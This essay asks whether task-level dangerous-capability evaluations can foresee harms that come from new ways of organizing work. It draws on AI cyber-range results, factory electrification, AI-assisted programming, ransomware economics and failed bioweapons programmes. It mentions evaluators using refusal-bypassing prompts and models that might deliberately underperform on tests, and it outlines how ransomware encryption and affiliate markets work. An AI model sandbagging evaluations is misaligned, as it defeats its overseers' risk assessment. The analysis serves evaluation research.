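# Can task-level AI evaluations anticipate risks from new ways of organizing work?

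## What a dangerous-capability evaluation tests and what it assumes

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests, as do public bodies like the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The results influence whether a company releases a model, to whom, and with what protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that ties precautions to test results. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, such frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

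Dangerous-capability evaluations test what a model makes possible, not whether it behaves as its makers intended. A model that follows every instruction can still be dangerous if a criminal gives the instructions. Most of these tests are task-level evaluations, which score separate, well-specified tasks and hold fixed or leave out the organization that would surround the model in real use. Evaluators then infer from the scores what harm the model could enable.

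### From a named harm to a decision

An evaluation starts from a precisely stated harm. For example, an outsider with limited access to a company's network could gain control of the whole network, then copy or lock the company's files. The evaluators next write a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, by which steps and with what resources. In this example, the attacker might be a small criminal group with some money and moderate skills. The group would map the network, steal passwords, move between machines and take over an administrator's account.

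*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares causing harm to getting over a gate with a ladder. A state, gang or laboratory already has some of the rungs, such as expertise, money, staff and authority, and AI may supply some of the missing ones. The important measure is uplift, which is how much more the actor achieves with the AI than with the best alternative without it. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, however well it scores.

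Evaluators can't ethically rehearse the break-in on a real company, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe exercises that require the same abilities. There are four main formats. Question sets test what a model knows, such as whether it can spot the flaw in a piece of code. In agent tasks, the model uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. The usual cyber version is "capture the flag", where the goal is to find a hidden string of text on a vulnerable machine. Simulated networks, or cyber ranges, combine many such problems into one long attack. Human trials measure uplift directly by giving two groups of people the same job and only one group access to the model.

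How capable a model appears can depend a good deal on the test format. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. AISI also tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated company network very like the one in the example. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. From the capture-the-flag score alone, AISI would have learned little about how far the model gets when each step depends on the one before.

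Scores on separate tasks can also become too close to distinguish between models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compared two OpenAI models. On single network-attack challenges, the newer model had an average success rate of 100%, compared with 94% for the older one. The newer model also solved a longer scenario that every earlier OpenAI model had failed.

Once evaluators have the tasks, they try to get the model's best performance through better prompts, tools, extra training and more computing time, a process called elicitation. Much of this effort goes into the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working. How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes matching the effort to the attacker. Evaluators would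 use prompts that get around the model's refusals to represent an attacker with basic skills, and would retrain the model, optimize prompts systematically and build scaffolds to represent an expert. The paper also proposes that they record the match in advance, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.

The evaluators then compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from a high-level goal alone. No benchmark score translates neatly into either condition, so the comparison takes judgement. In its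 June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but below the threshold for novel ones. It described the second finding as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The last step is the decision, and OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra shows the whole sequence. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra did well on that set too, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then directed it at a hardened browser and operating system, and it broke through both. OpenAI concluded in *Path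 to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. By then the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the general release on September 3.

### The inference and its premises

OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" points to the reasoning that makes these tests useful to a developer. A low score is supposed to rule a harm out. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, set out what this takes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list ten assumptions behind current practice, and the core of them comes down to three premises:

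1. The proxy tasks represent the steps of the harm, on every route the actor might take to it.
2. If evaluators cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, the actor cannot cause the harm with the model's help.
3. As models improve, weaker precursor abilities appear before the dangerous ones, early enough for a test to catch them.

If the first two premises hold and the current model fails the test, it does not enable the actor to cause the harm. The third premise extends this conclusion to models that do not exist yet, so the developer may continue training until the next round of tests.

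The first premise is demanding because success at the proxy has to be *necessary* for the harm. Lock-picking is a fair proxy for burglary only if there is no other way into the house. In one of AISI's own tests, a model found another way in. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company network, and its designers did not plant a route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models took over the network in every completed run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a misconfigured router let a model reach the protected services without first compromising the outer machines. If AISI had used "compromises an outer machine" as a proxy, a model could have failed it and still taken over the network.

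Evaluators can partly measure how closely a proxy tracks what it stands in for. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a numerical index of similarity between tasks. A proxy would have to predict performance on similar tasks before evaluators applied its results to less similar ones, for example by explaining more than a quarter of the variation in new data. This would improve on intuition, though a proxy could meet that threshold and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

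The second premise can fail even when the tasks are right, because the evaluators may not have elicited the model's full capability. Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes an example from that year. On a benchmark of one common type of software flaw, testers found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the examples. Another team put the same model in a better scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

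To assess the risk of people misusing a model, evaluators need only be better than the attackers at drawing out its abilities. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to versions of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a determined state in any case. Assessing the risk of a model acting on its own against its developer's wishes is much harder, because such a model might use abilities that no human had found or deliberately perform badly in the test.

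A 2024 statement by Google DeepMind describes the plan for detecting precursors, which is to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reaches a critical level. The plan can fail if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests, or if one underlying improvement produces both at once. In cyber, the precursors have come first so far. Models solved isolated tasks, then the weakly defended network in April 2026, and the hardened one later that year. But on the Zero Energy range, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, so there was no period of partial success to serve as a warning.

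### Why success and failure show different things

Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but a model can fail for reasons other than inability. Test results are therefore lower bounds on ability. For example, AISI found that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial control equipment. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. By May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

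Even a success gives only a lower bound on the model's ability in the test, and inferring real-world harm from it requires a separate argument. The Last Ones had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff. The evaluation framework *FUSE* (2026) defines dangerous capability as a potential, with actual harm also depending on the user's intent, the setting and any filters on the model's output.

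Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks the ability. This seems right for the tests they were considering but too strong as a general rule. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having some ability before testing, and evaluators would detect the ability 90% of the time if it were there. If they don't find it, the chance falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. With a detection rate of 50%, it falls only to about 33%. A failed test can therefore be good evidence if the evaluators were likely to find the ability. But nobody knows the detection rate, and there is no accepted method for measuring it. This is the strongest reason for their objection, and more testing of the same kind does not remove it.

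### The organization around the tasks

The detection rate depends partly on who would use the model and how they would arrange their work. In the Zero Energy test, a model worked from a bare objective without human guidance. Zorz notes AISI's caveat that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the results, and that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, makes the related point that several moderate abilities may support effective action when a suitable workflow combines them.

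In the study of organizations, an organizational form is a way of dividing tasks, information, authority and rewards among people, machines or both. A complement is something that raises the value of another thing. Suppose a restaurant where each cook makes whole meals to order buys an oven that can roast twenty chickens at once. At first the oven changes little, since each cook still roasts one chicken at a time. Then the owner has one cook roast for everybody in the afternoon and the others finish plates in the evening, and the kitchen serves far more people. The new division of work is a complement to the oven. A test of how well the oven roasts one chicken would have given the same score before and after the change.

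Evaluators can test some ways of organizing work themselves, such as a scaffold that splits a job among several copies of a model or a trial that puts people in teams. But they can test only the ones they think of. The CSIS ladder also treats the actor's staff and authority as already in place, though a group might rearrange them once it has the AI.

In the break-in example, the threat model assumed a small group attacking one company. Suppose the same group instead uses AI agents for the routine work of attacking hundreds of networks, while its members choose the victims and negotiate the ransoms. The AI model and its scores on the test tasks are unchanged. Do those scores still help predict how much harm the group can do?

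## How electricity and computers raised output after work was reorganized

American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but the largest rise in output came about forty years later, after many owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors.

### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts ran from these to shorter shafts, and from there down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were working. If a shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room and sometimes in the whole factory.

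At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s some owners began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. This "group drive" made new kinds of building practical. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had workshops in six wings, which would have been very awkward to reach with belts from a main shaft. A few manufacturers put a motor on each machine, an arrangement called "unit drive" that needed no shafts.

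Owners could now place machines in the order the work passed through them. Cranes could travel over any part of the floor, and roofs no longer had to carry the weight of the shafts. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, add that the new factories could be single-storey, with materials moving through them faster and more reliably. Owners could also alter one department without shutting down the rest.

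The energy that motors saved mattered little, though it was the obvious thing to measure. According to Devine, group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of the total. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers. Crocker was summarizing manufacturers' own estimates, which may have been too high. But even if the true gains were a tenth as large, the extra output would still have outweighed the saving on fuel.

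An engineer who ran one lathe from a shaft and then from its own motor would have measured the fuel saving but missed the gains from reorganizing the factory. People could still foresee the larger change. By 1904, most observers expected unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, to take over for nearly all large tools, although electricity still drove less than a quarter of factory machinery. They could learn from factories that had already tried it, because manufacturers described their experience at engineers' meetings.

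### The forty-year delay and the dispute about it

The economist Paul David made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan produced their electric lamps in 1879, and the first central power stations opened in 1881. In 1899 electricity supplied only about 5% of the power that drove factory machines, and its share did not reach half until about 1920. When David wrote, companies had spent heavily on computers with little visible effect on the productivity statistics. His comparison implied that it was too early to be disappointed, because the memory chip and the microprocessor were then about twenty years old, as the lamp and the power station had been in 1900.

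The gains from electricity were large when they came. David and Wright calculate that US manufacturing output, relative to the capital and labour used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so the cause was probably something most of them shared.

The delay was partly due to the price of electricity, which was high until after about 1914. But David and Wright attribute much of it to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth tearing down just to get a better layout. In the 1920s, when conditions favoured investment, firms built new plants and could design them for unit drive from the start. Some old factories lasted for decades more, and Devine mentions one in Maine, a shoe factory, that used an electric motor to turn its long shafts until 1962.

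Changes in the labor market also helped raise output. Before 1914, more than a million European immigrants arrived in the United States each year, but war and then legislation ended this. Relative to other prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think electrification and these labor market changes reinforced each other, because a stoppage cost more in an electrified plant, which made reliable, experienced workers more valuable.

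Other economic historians doubt that the surge was so sudden. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend in output per worker from the business cycle. They found that part of the 1920s boom was cyclical and that most of the lasting acceleration fell between 1906 and 1924. Measured over long periods, growth rose from about 1.3% a year in 1889–1906 to 2.2% in 1906–1929, which is substantial but much less dramatic than the figures for the 1920s alone. The acceleration also began early in electrification, when electric motors supplied only a quarter of the power for machinery (as of 1909).

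In a later paper, *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general boost to productivity. They also found that electricity use across 108 British industries in 1930 and 1935 was at best moderately correlated with output per worker, and by many measures only weakly.

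These results are evidence against the idea that electricity raises output wherever it spreads. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the gains depended on reorganizing the factory, because electricity use doesn't show whether anyone had moved the machines. A British mill that ran its old shafts from a motor would count as electrified, but it should have gained little if the gains depended on reorganization. Productivity gains that started early could also fit the claim, since group drive already allowed some rearrangement before the First World War. But without records of the layout and output of many factories, the evidence for the claim is mostly what engineers reported at the time and when productivity rose, and the timing is disputed. It seems safe to say that the new layouts were worth much more than the fuel savings, but how much of the national surge they explain is uncertain.

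### Computers and the investment that accounts leave out

For computers, economists could compare firms directly, as Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt did in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (2002). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper and earlier work by Brynjolfsson for the conclusion that the large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when firms also reorganized workflows, acquired new skills and decentralized decision-making. These changes were complements to the computers, in the sense introduced earlier.

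Comparisons between firms share a weakness with the factory history, which is that companies chose their own technology and way of organizing work. Well-run companies may be more likely both to buy computers and to let junior staff make more decisions, so some of the apparent benefit of combining the two could come from good management.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson offer an explanation for why the gains were so hard to see at first, which they call the productivity J-curve. A new technology often needs investment in new procedures and training, which company accounts mostly do not record as investment.

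Suppose a firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a year. It buys new software and takes 10 employees off production for a year to redesign how everybody works. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity drops by 10%, but the figures leave out the value of the redesign. The next year, all 100 employees work in production and make 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28%, from 0.9 units per employee to 1.15, though it is only 15% higher than before the redesign. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises above its original level, roughly in the shape of a J.

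A small measured effect in a technology's early years is only weak evidence that its later effect will be small, but it isn't evidence of a large one either. A firm that redesigns its work badly also loses a year of output, and for a while its figures look the same as those of a firm at the bottom of the productivity J-curve.

### What AI has done to programmers' output

Programming is the best place to look for the same pattern with AI, because programmers adopted AI tools early and their work leaves detailed records. The usual unit of that work is the pull request, a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging it into the program's main version.

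In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. He and his colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the request.

To estimate AI's share of this, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as use increased. Their preferred estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026. The size of the effect is uncertain. Two alternative methods put the average gain at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically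 significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The company also had to change how it checked code, because it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

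This last possibility would reverse the J-curve. Programmers learn how a system works partly by reviewing each other's changes, so review is also an investment that the accounts leave out. A company that cuts back on review gets more measured output now but may produce less later. Nobody has shown that this happened here, but a rising count of pull requests could not rule it out.

Other companies and projects have made similar changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI and found that human review generally declined as signs of automation increased. AI-assisted pull requests were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor suitable weight, so a few very active contributors may account for it. *Level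 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that only 1% of the developers it surveyed had no experience of AI review, but its results do not support the idea that AI review solves the problem of keeping up with the volume of code.

Turning pull requests into software that people use takes further work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through every stage up to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all the tools together, including agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (small saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases.

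Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate that AI output is a poor substitute for this work, so even unlimited code would raise releases only by a limited amount if the human work stayed the same. They also found that the number of new apps had grown in four large app marketplaces, sharply in two, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Either the extra apps were poor or people had not found them, and the data do not show which.

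The study mostly covers public code and leaves out the software that companies write for their own use. For the code it covers, someone who timed a programmer working with AI would have greatly overestimated the effect on finished software, whereas the error in the factories was an underestimate. A task score leaves out both the bottlenecks in the present organization and the gains from a better one, so relying on it can lead to either error.

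### Does the delay give society time?

If organizations change slowly, AI's effects on society may arrive well after the abilities that make them possible. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. If so, a dangerous test result would usually come some time before widespread harm, and governments and companies could use that time to prepare. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan urge institutional reform rather than waiting, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

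The main reply is that new organizations have nothing to rebuild, and the history of electricity gives this some support. The Keating Wheel Company did not have to wait for an old plant to wear out, and it had its six wings more than twenty years before electricity supplied half of factory power. The forty years are how long American industry as a whole took to change, not how long one new factory took. The owner of a team of AI agents has no staff to retrain and can set the team up far faster than anyone could build a plant.

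A more recent hint comes from the software company. Starting to use AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues caution that the newer repositories also use more modern technology. Both kinds belong to the same company, so the result compares old and new code, and only loosely compares old and new organizations.

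Newcomers also face delays. Someone has to work out the new arrangement, and Keating could only build around group drive because few people in 1897 knew how to do better. The software company was close to an ideal case, with generous AI budgets and plenty of new code, but its developers still needed about nine months of AI use to double their output. A newcomer can also produce a great deal without having much effect, as in the app marketplaces, because customers have to find a product and want it.

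That last obstacle is much less reassuring when the product is harmful, because an attack, unlike an app, doesn't depend on its targets choosing to use it. Defenders also often work in long-established organizations, such as hospitals and power companies, with old equipment and settled procedures. If they reorganize slowly while attackers start afresh, the delay helps the attackers.

How soon a harm could occur depends a good deal on how many organizations have to change first. AI could put a large share of office workers out of a job only if thousands of firms rearranged their work, which the experience of electricity and computers suggests could take years. But a single group could carry out a break-in at a power company, and the average pace of change is a poor guide to how soon the first such group will learn to use AI well.

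## Ransomware and biological weapons: how organization shaped past harms

If organization matters for harm as it did for factory output, there should be past cases in which a dangerous technique existed for years before anyone did much damage with it. One way to look for them is to back-test, which means estimating what a test would have predicted if someone had run it at an earlier date. This involves listing, for each harm, the abilities it required, when each first existed, when serious harm began and what changed in between. Nobody ran dangerous-capability evaluations in 1989 or 1996, so anyone doing a back-test has to guess what they would have found, and hindsight can easily influence the guess.

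### Ransomware before it paid

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for unlocking them. The first known case came in December 1989, when Joseph Popp, an American biologist, sent out about 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. Tom's Hardware's *The first-ever ransomware dropped 35 years ago disguised as a floppy* reports that they went to subscribers to the magazine PC Business World, people on various mailing lists and delegates to a World Health Organization conference. After 90 startups, the program scrambled the computer's file names and asked for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Purdue University's *Viruses of the 80s* explains that it earned little because victims could easily recover their files. The unlocking key was in the program itself.

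Young and Yung (1996) removed this weakness in *Cryptovirology* by using public-key cryptography, in which a public key locks data and a different, secret key unlocks it. The malicious program carries only the public key. On each victim's computer, it generates a new random key, encrypts the files with it, locks the random key with the public key and erases the unlocked copy. The victim sends the locked key to the attacker along with the payment, and the attacker unlocks it and sends it back. The attacker never reveals the secret key, and the key that one victim buys can't decrypt another victim's files.

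Many experts were unimpressed. In a later article, *Cryptovirology: The Birth, Neglect, and Explosion of Ransomware*, Young and Yung recall hearing that the attack was pointless because the attacker would gain no more than by wiping the hard drive, and that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book found it of "little practical use" to people who seriously studied malicious software. For more than a decade, little happened to contradict the critics.

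Getting paid was difficult because somebody had to rent a post office box and empty it. Young and Yung had suggested demanding electronic money, and Bitcoin, which began in 2009, suited this purpose. A Bitcoin account need not carry its owner's name, but it is far from anonymous because every transaction is public, which is why researchers can add up ransoms. CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, typically demanded a few hundred dollars in Bitcoin. The Department of Justice (2014) said in a speech that CryptoLocker had attacked more than 200,000 computers by April 2014 and had collected an estimated $27 million or more in its first two months.

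### From lone programmers to a market

Even with Bitcoin, most ransomware earned little. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) traced payments to 35 families of ransomware (sets of closely related programs) and found that three of them took 86% of the money. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) puts the total traced in this research at only $12.8 million for 2013 to 2017. That is a minimum, since the official estimate for CryptoLocker alone was twice as large. Still, the other 32 families could lock files and collect money, and they earned very little between them.

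In those years the same person usually wrote the program and spread it, often by mass email, and demanded the same ransom from every victim. Then criminals began to divide the work. In ransomware as a service, a core team of developers rents its software to affiliates, who break into networks and carry out the attacks. *A Tale of Two Markets* (Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis, 2022) dates the first reports of this arrangement to 2016 and its wide adoption to 2019.

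Affiliates normally keep most of the ransom. LockBit, one of the largest groups, advertised that affiliates would keep 80% and the developers would get 20%, according to research that Cable and colleagues cite. The developers would therefore get $200,000 of a $1 million ransom, even though the affiliate did all of the breaking in. Affiliates who dislike the terms can move to another group.

Some criminals specialize further as initial access brokers, who break into companies' networks and sell the access. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, found that different ransomware groups were buying from the same brokers. The brokers' traceable income is small, about $14 million in 2025 according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. But the report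 behind that story, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, found that ransom payments tended to rise in the 30 days after unusually large payments to brokers. The average price of access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, partly because of automation, including AI-assisted tools.

With this division of labour, each participant needed fewer skills. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in *Ransomware extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* that criminals no longer needed advanced knowledge of computing, because they could get software that did much of the hard work. The Conti group had a manual, later leaked, that enabled novices to break into company networks. Affiliates could also spend more time on each victim. Some read a company's stolen financial documents to work out how much it could pay. Many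 threatened to publish the files as well as keep them locked, so a company with good backups still had a reason to pay.

To measure how much the new arrangement earned, Oosthoek and colleagues collected data on 13,497 payments, worth about $101 million, to 87 ransomware operations. The 71 that individuals or small groups ran on their own earned $5.5 million, an average of about $77,000 each. The 16 that rented their software to affiliates earned $95.7 million, an average of about $6 million each. The data come partly from voluntary reports, and Oosthoek and colleagues warn that one rental group, NetWalker, may be overrepresented. Excluding NetWalker's $26.7 million, the rental groups averaged about $4.6 million.

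A gap this large is unlikely to be an accident of the data, but organization may not explain all of it. The rental groups earned most of their money after 2019, when the average ransom was rising anyway. A developer with unusually good software is also more likely to attract affiliates, so some of these groups may have become organized because they were already successful.

### Payments since 2019

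Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has published worldwide estimates since 2019. Cable and colleagues collected its figures up to 2023. TechRadar's *Less than half of ransomware incidents end in payment* gives a revised total for that year, and The Record reports the two most recent estimates.

| Year | Estimated ransomware payments worldwide |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million |
| 2020 | $905 million |
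| 2021 | $983 million |
| 2022 | $567 million |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion, later revised to over $1.2 billion |
| 2024 | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million, expected to reach about $900 million |

Chainalysis usually raises its estimates as it identifies more of the criminals' accounts. Its first figure for 2020 was only $350 million. FinCEN's totals, which come from reports by US financial institutions, are $2.4 billion for 2013 through 2021, $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. These totals leave out payments the institutions did not notice and include some that people attempted but did not complete.

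Ransomware payments roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2020. By then the method of locking files was 24 years old and Bitcoin was 11, so neither can explain the timing. The spread of the rental model can, though the pandemic also contributed. For instance, criminals used NetWalker to target hospitals during the first lockdown.

Later police action came closer to an experiment, because it disrupted the groups while anyone could still learn how to lock files. US authorities disrupted a leading group, ALPHV/BlackCat, in December 2023, and American and British authorities disrupted LockBit two months later. Payments to LockBit fell by about 79% between the first and second halves of 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 35% as Victims Resist Demands*. In FinCEN's data, the number of incidents fell by only 2% that year, while payments fell by a third. The Record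 reports that the takedowns left behind many small, independent groups, many of which use badly designed software that defenders can unlock, a flaw shared by Popp's disks.

I would be too quick to credit all of this to the takedowns, because victims changed as well.

About 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, a record low, as companies got better at recovering and regulators discouraged payment. Lower payments do not mean less harm. Criminals claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than the year before, and the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone did about $2.5 billion of economic damage, three times the total ransoms traced worldwide that year.

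### What a test in 1996 would have found

Self-spreading software existed by 1988, malware that demanded a ransom by 1989, encryption that victims could not undo by 1996, and Bitcoin by 2009. Renting ransomware to affiliates became common in 2019. Total ransom payments reached tens of millions of dollars in 2013 and hundreds of millions by 2019.

Evaluators running a task-level test in 1989 would have found that the lock did not work, and they would have been right not to worry about that program. In 1996 they would have found that all the technical parts worked. Repeating the test every year would have given the same result in 2005, when ransomware was a curiosity, and in 2020, when it was a major industry. The score would have correctly shown that the attack was possible, but not when the harm would come or how large it would be.

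An uplift trial might have been reassuring. Suppose evaluators in 1996 had given Young and Yung's program to half of a group of petty criminals and compared how much money each half could extort. The half with the program would probably have done little better, because they had no safe way to collect a ransom. With the same program in 2020, they could have bought access to victims' networks from a broker and taken payment in Bitcoin. Uplift can change while the tool stays the same, because it depends on what else the participants can obtain.

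With a good threat model, better evaluators could have anticipated more of the risk. Young and Yung named electronic money as the means of payment 13 years before Bitcoin, so evaluators could have reassessed the risk when Bitcoin arrived. The rental market would have been harder to foresee because it required no new technical ability that a test could detect. Lindy Cameron, then head of the National Cyber Security Centre, drew a similar lesson for defenders in remarks reported by The Record. She said that concentrating on particular strains of ransomware can be confusing or unhelpful because attacks rely on a complex supply chain.

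### Biological weapons and unwritten skill

Harm from ransomware came late, and several biological weapons programmes mostly failed to cause any, even though their leaders had many of the things that outsiders would have looked for.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that a programme's success depends on how it organizes and manages its work and on its social setting, as well as on information and expertise. In her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and identifies lack of access to specialized knowledge as the greatest barrier.

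Much of that knowledge is tacit: people have it but cannot fully write it down. An apprentice baker can read that dough should be kneaded until it feels right, but learns what "right" means by working beside someone who knows. In a large project, different people hold different parts of this knowledge, so the project depends on whether they work together, stay long enough to teach newcomers and tell each other what went wrong. This is especially difficult in secret programmes, because the rules that prevent leaks also stop colleagues from talking to each other.

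The Soviet programme had the resources of a superpower. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production facility in Kazakhstan, concluded that success depended on skills the staff had built up through experience, as well as on money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure. The study partly addressed the fear that Soviet scientists would take their knowledge abroad after the country broke up. Its findings suggest that many people overestimated how useful documents alone would have been to a buyer and underestimated the value of experienced staff.

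In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) subtitles her chapter on the Soviet programme "failed integration" and describes the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure". She is judging the programmes against their own goals, so neither label means that they were harmless. But both would have scored close to the maximum on a checklist of money, staff, equipment and scientific knowledge, and that score would have overestimated what they went on to do.

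Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, is the best-known case outside government. It had money and trained scientists, and it set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult's attempted biological attacks between 1990 and 1993 caused no known human injuries. It then turned to chemical weapons and in 1995 carried out a deadly nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway.

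*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) gives the fullest account of the cult. The research for it included interviews with key members, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Conditions in the cult were very bad for scientific work. Its leaders were paranoid and easily distracted, and they interrupted projects to pursue new ideas. The scientists were short of food and sleep and regularly took LSD.

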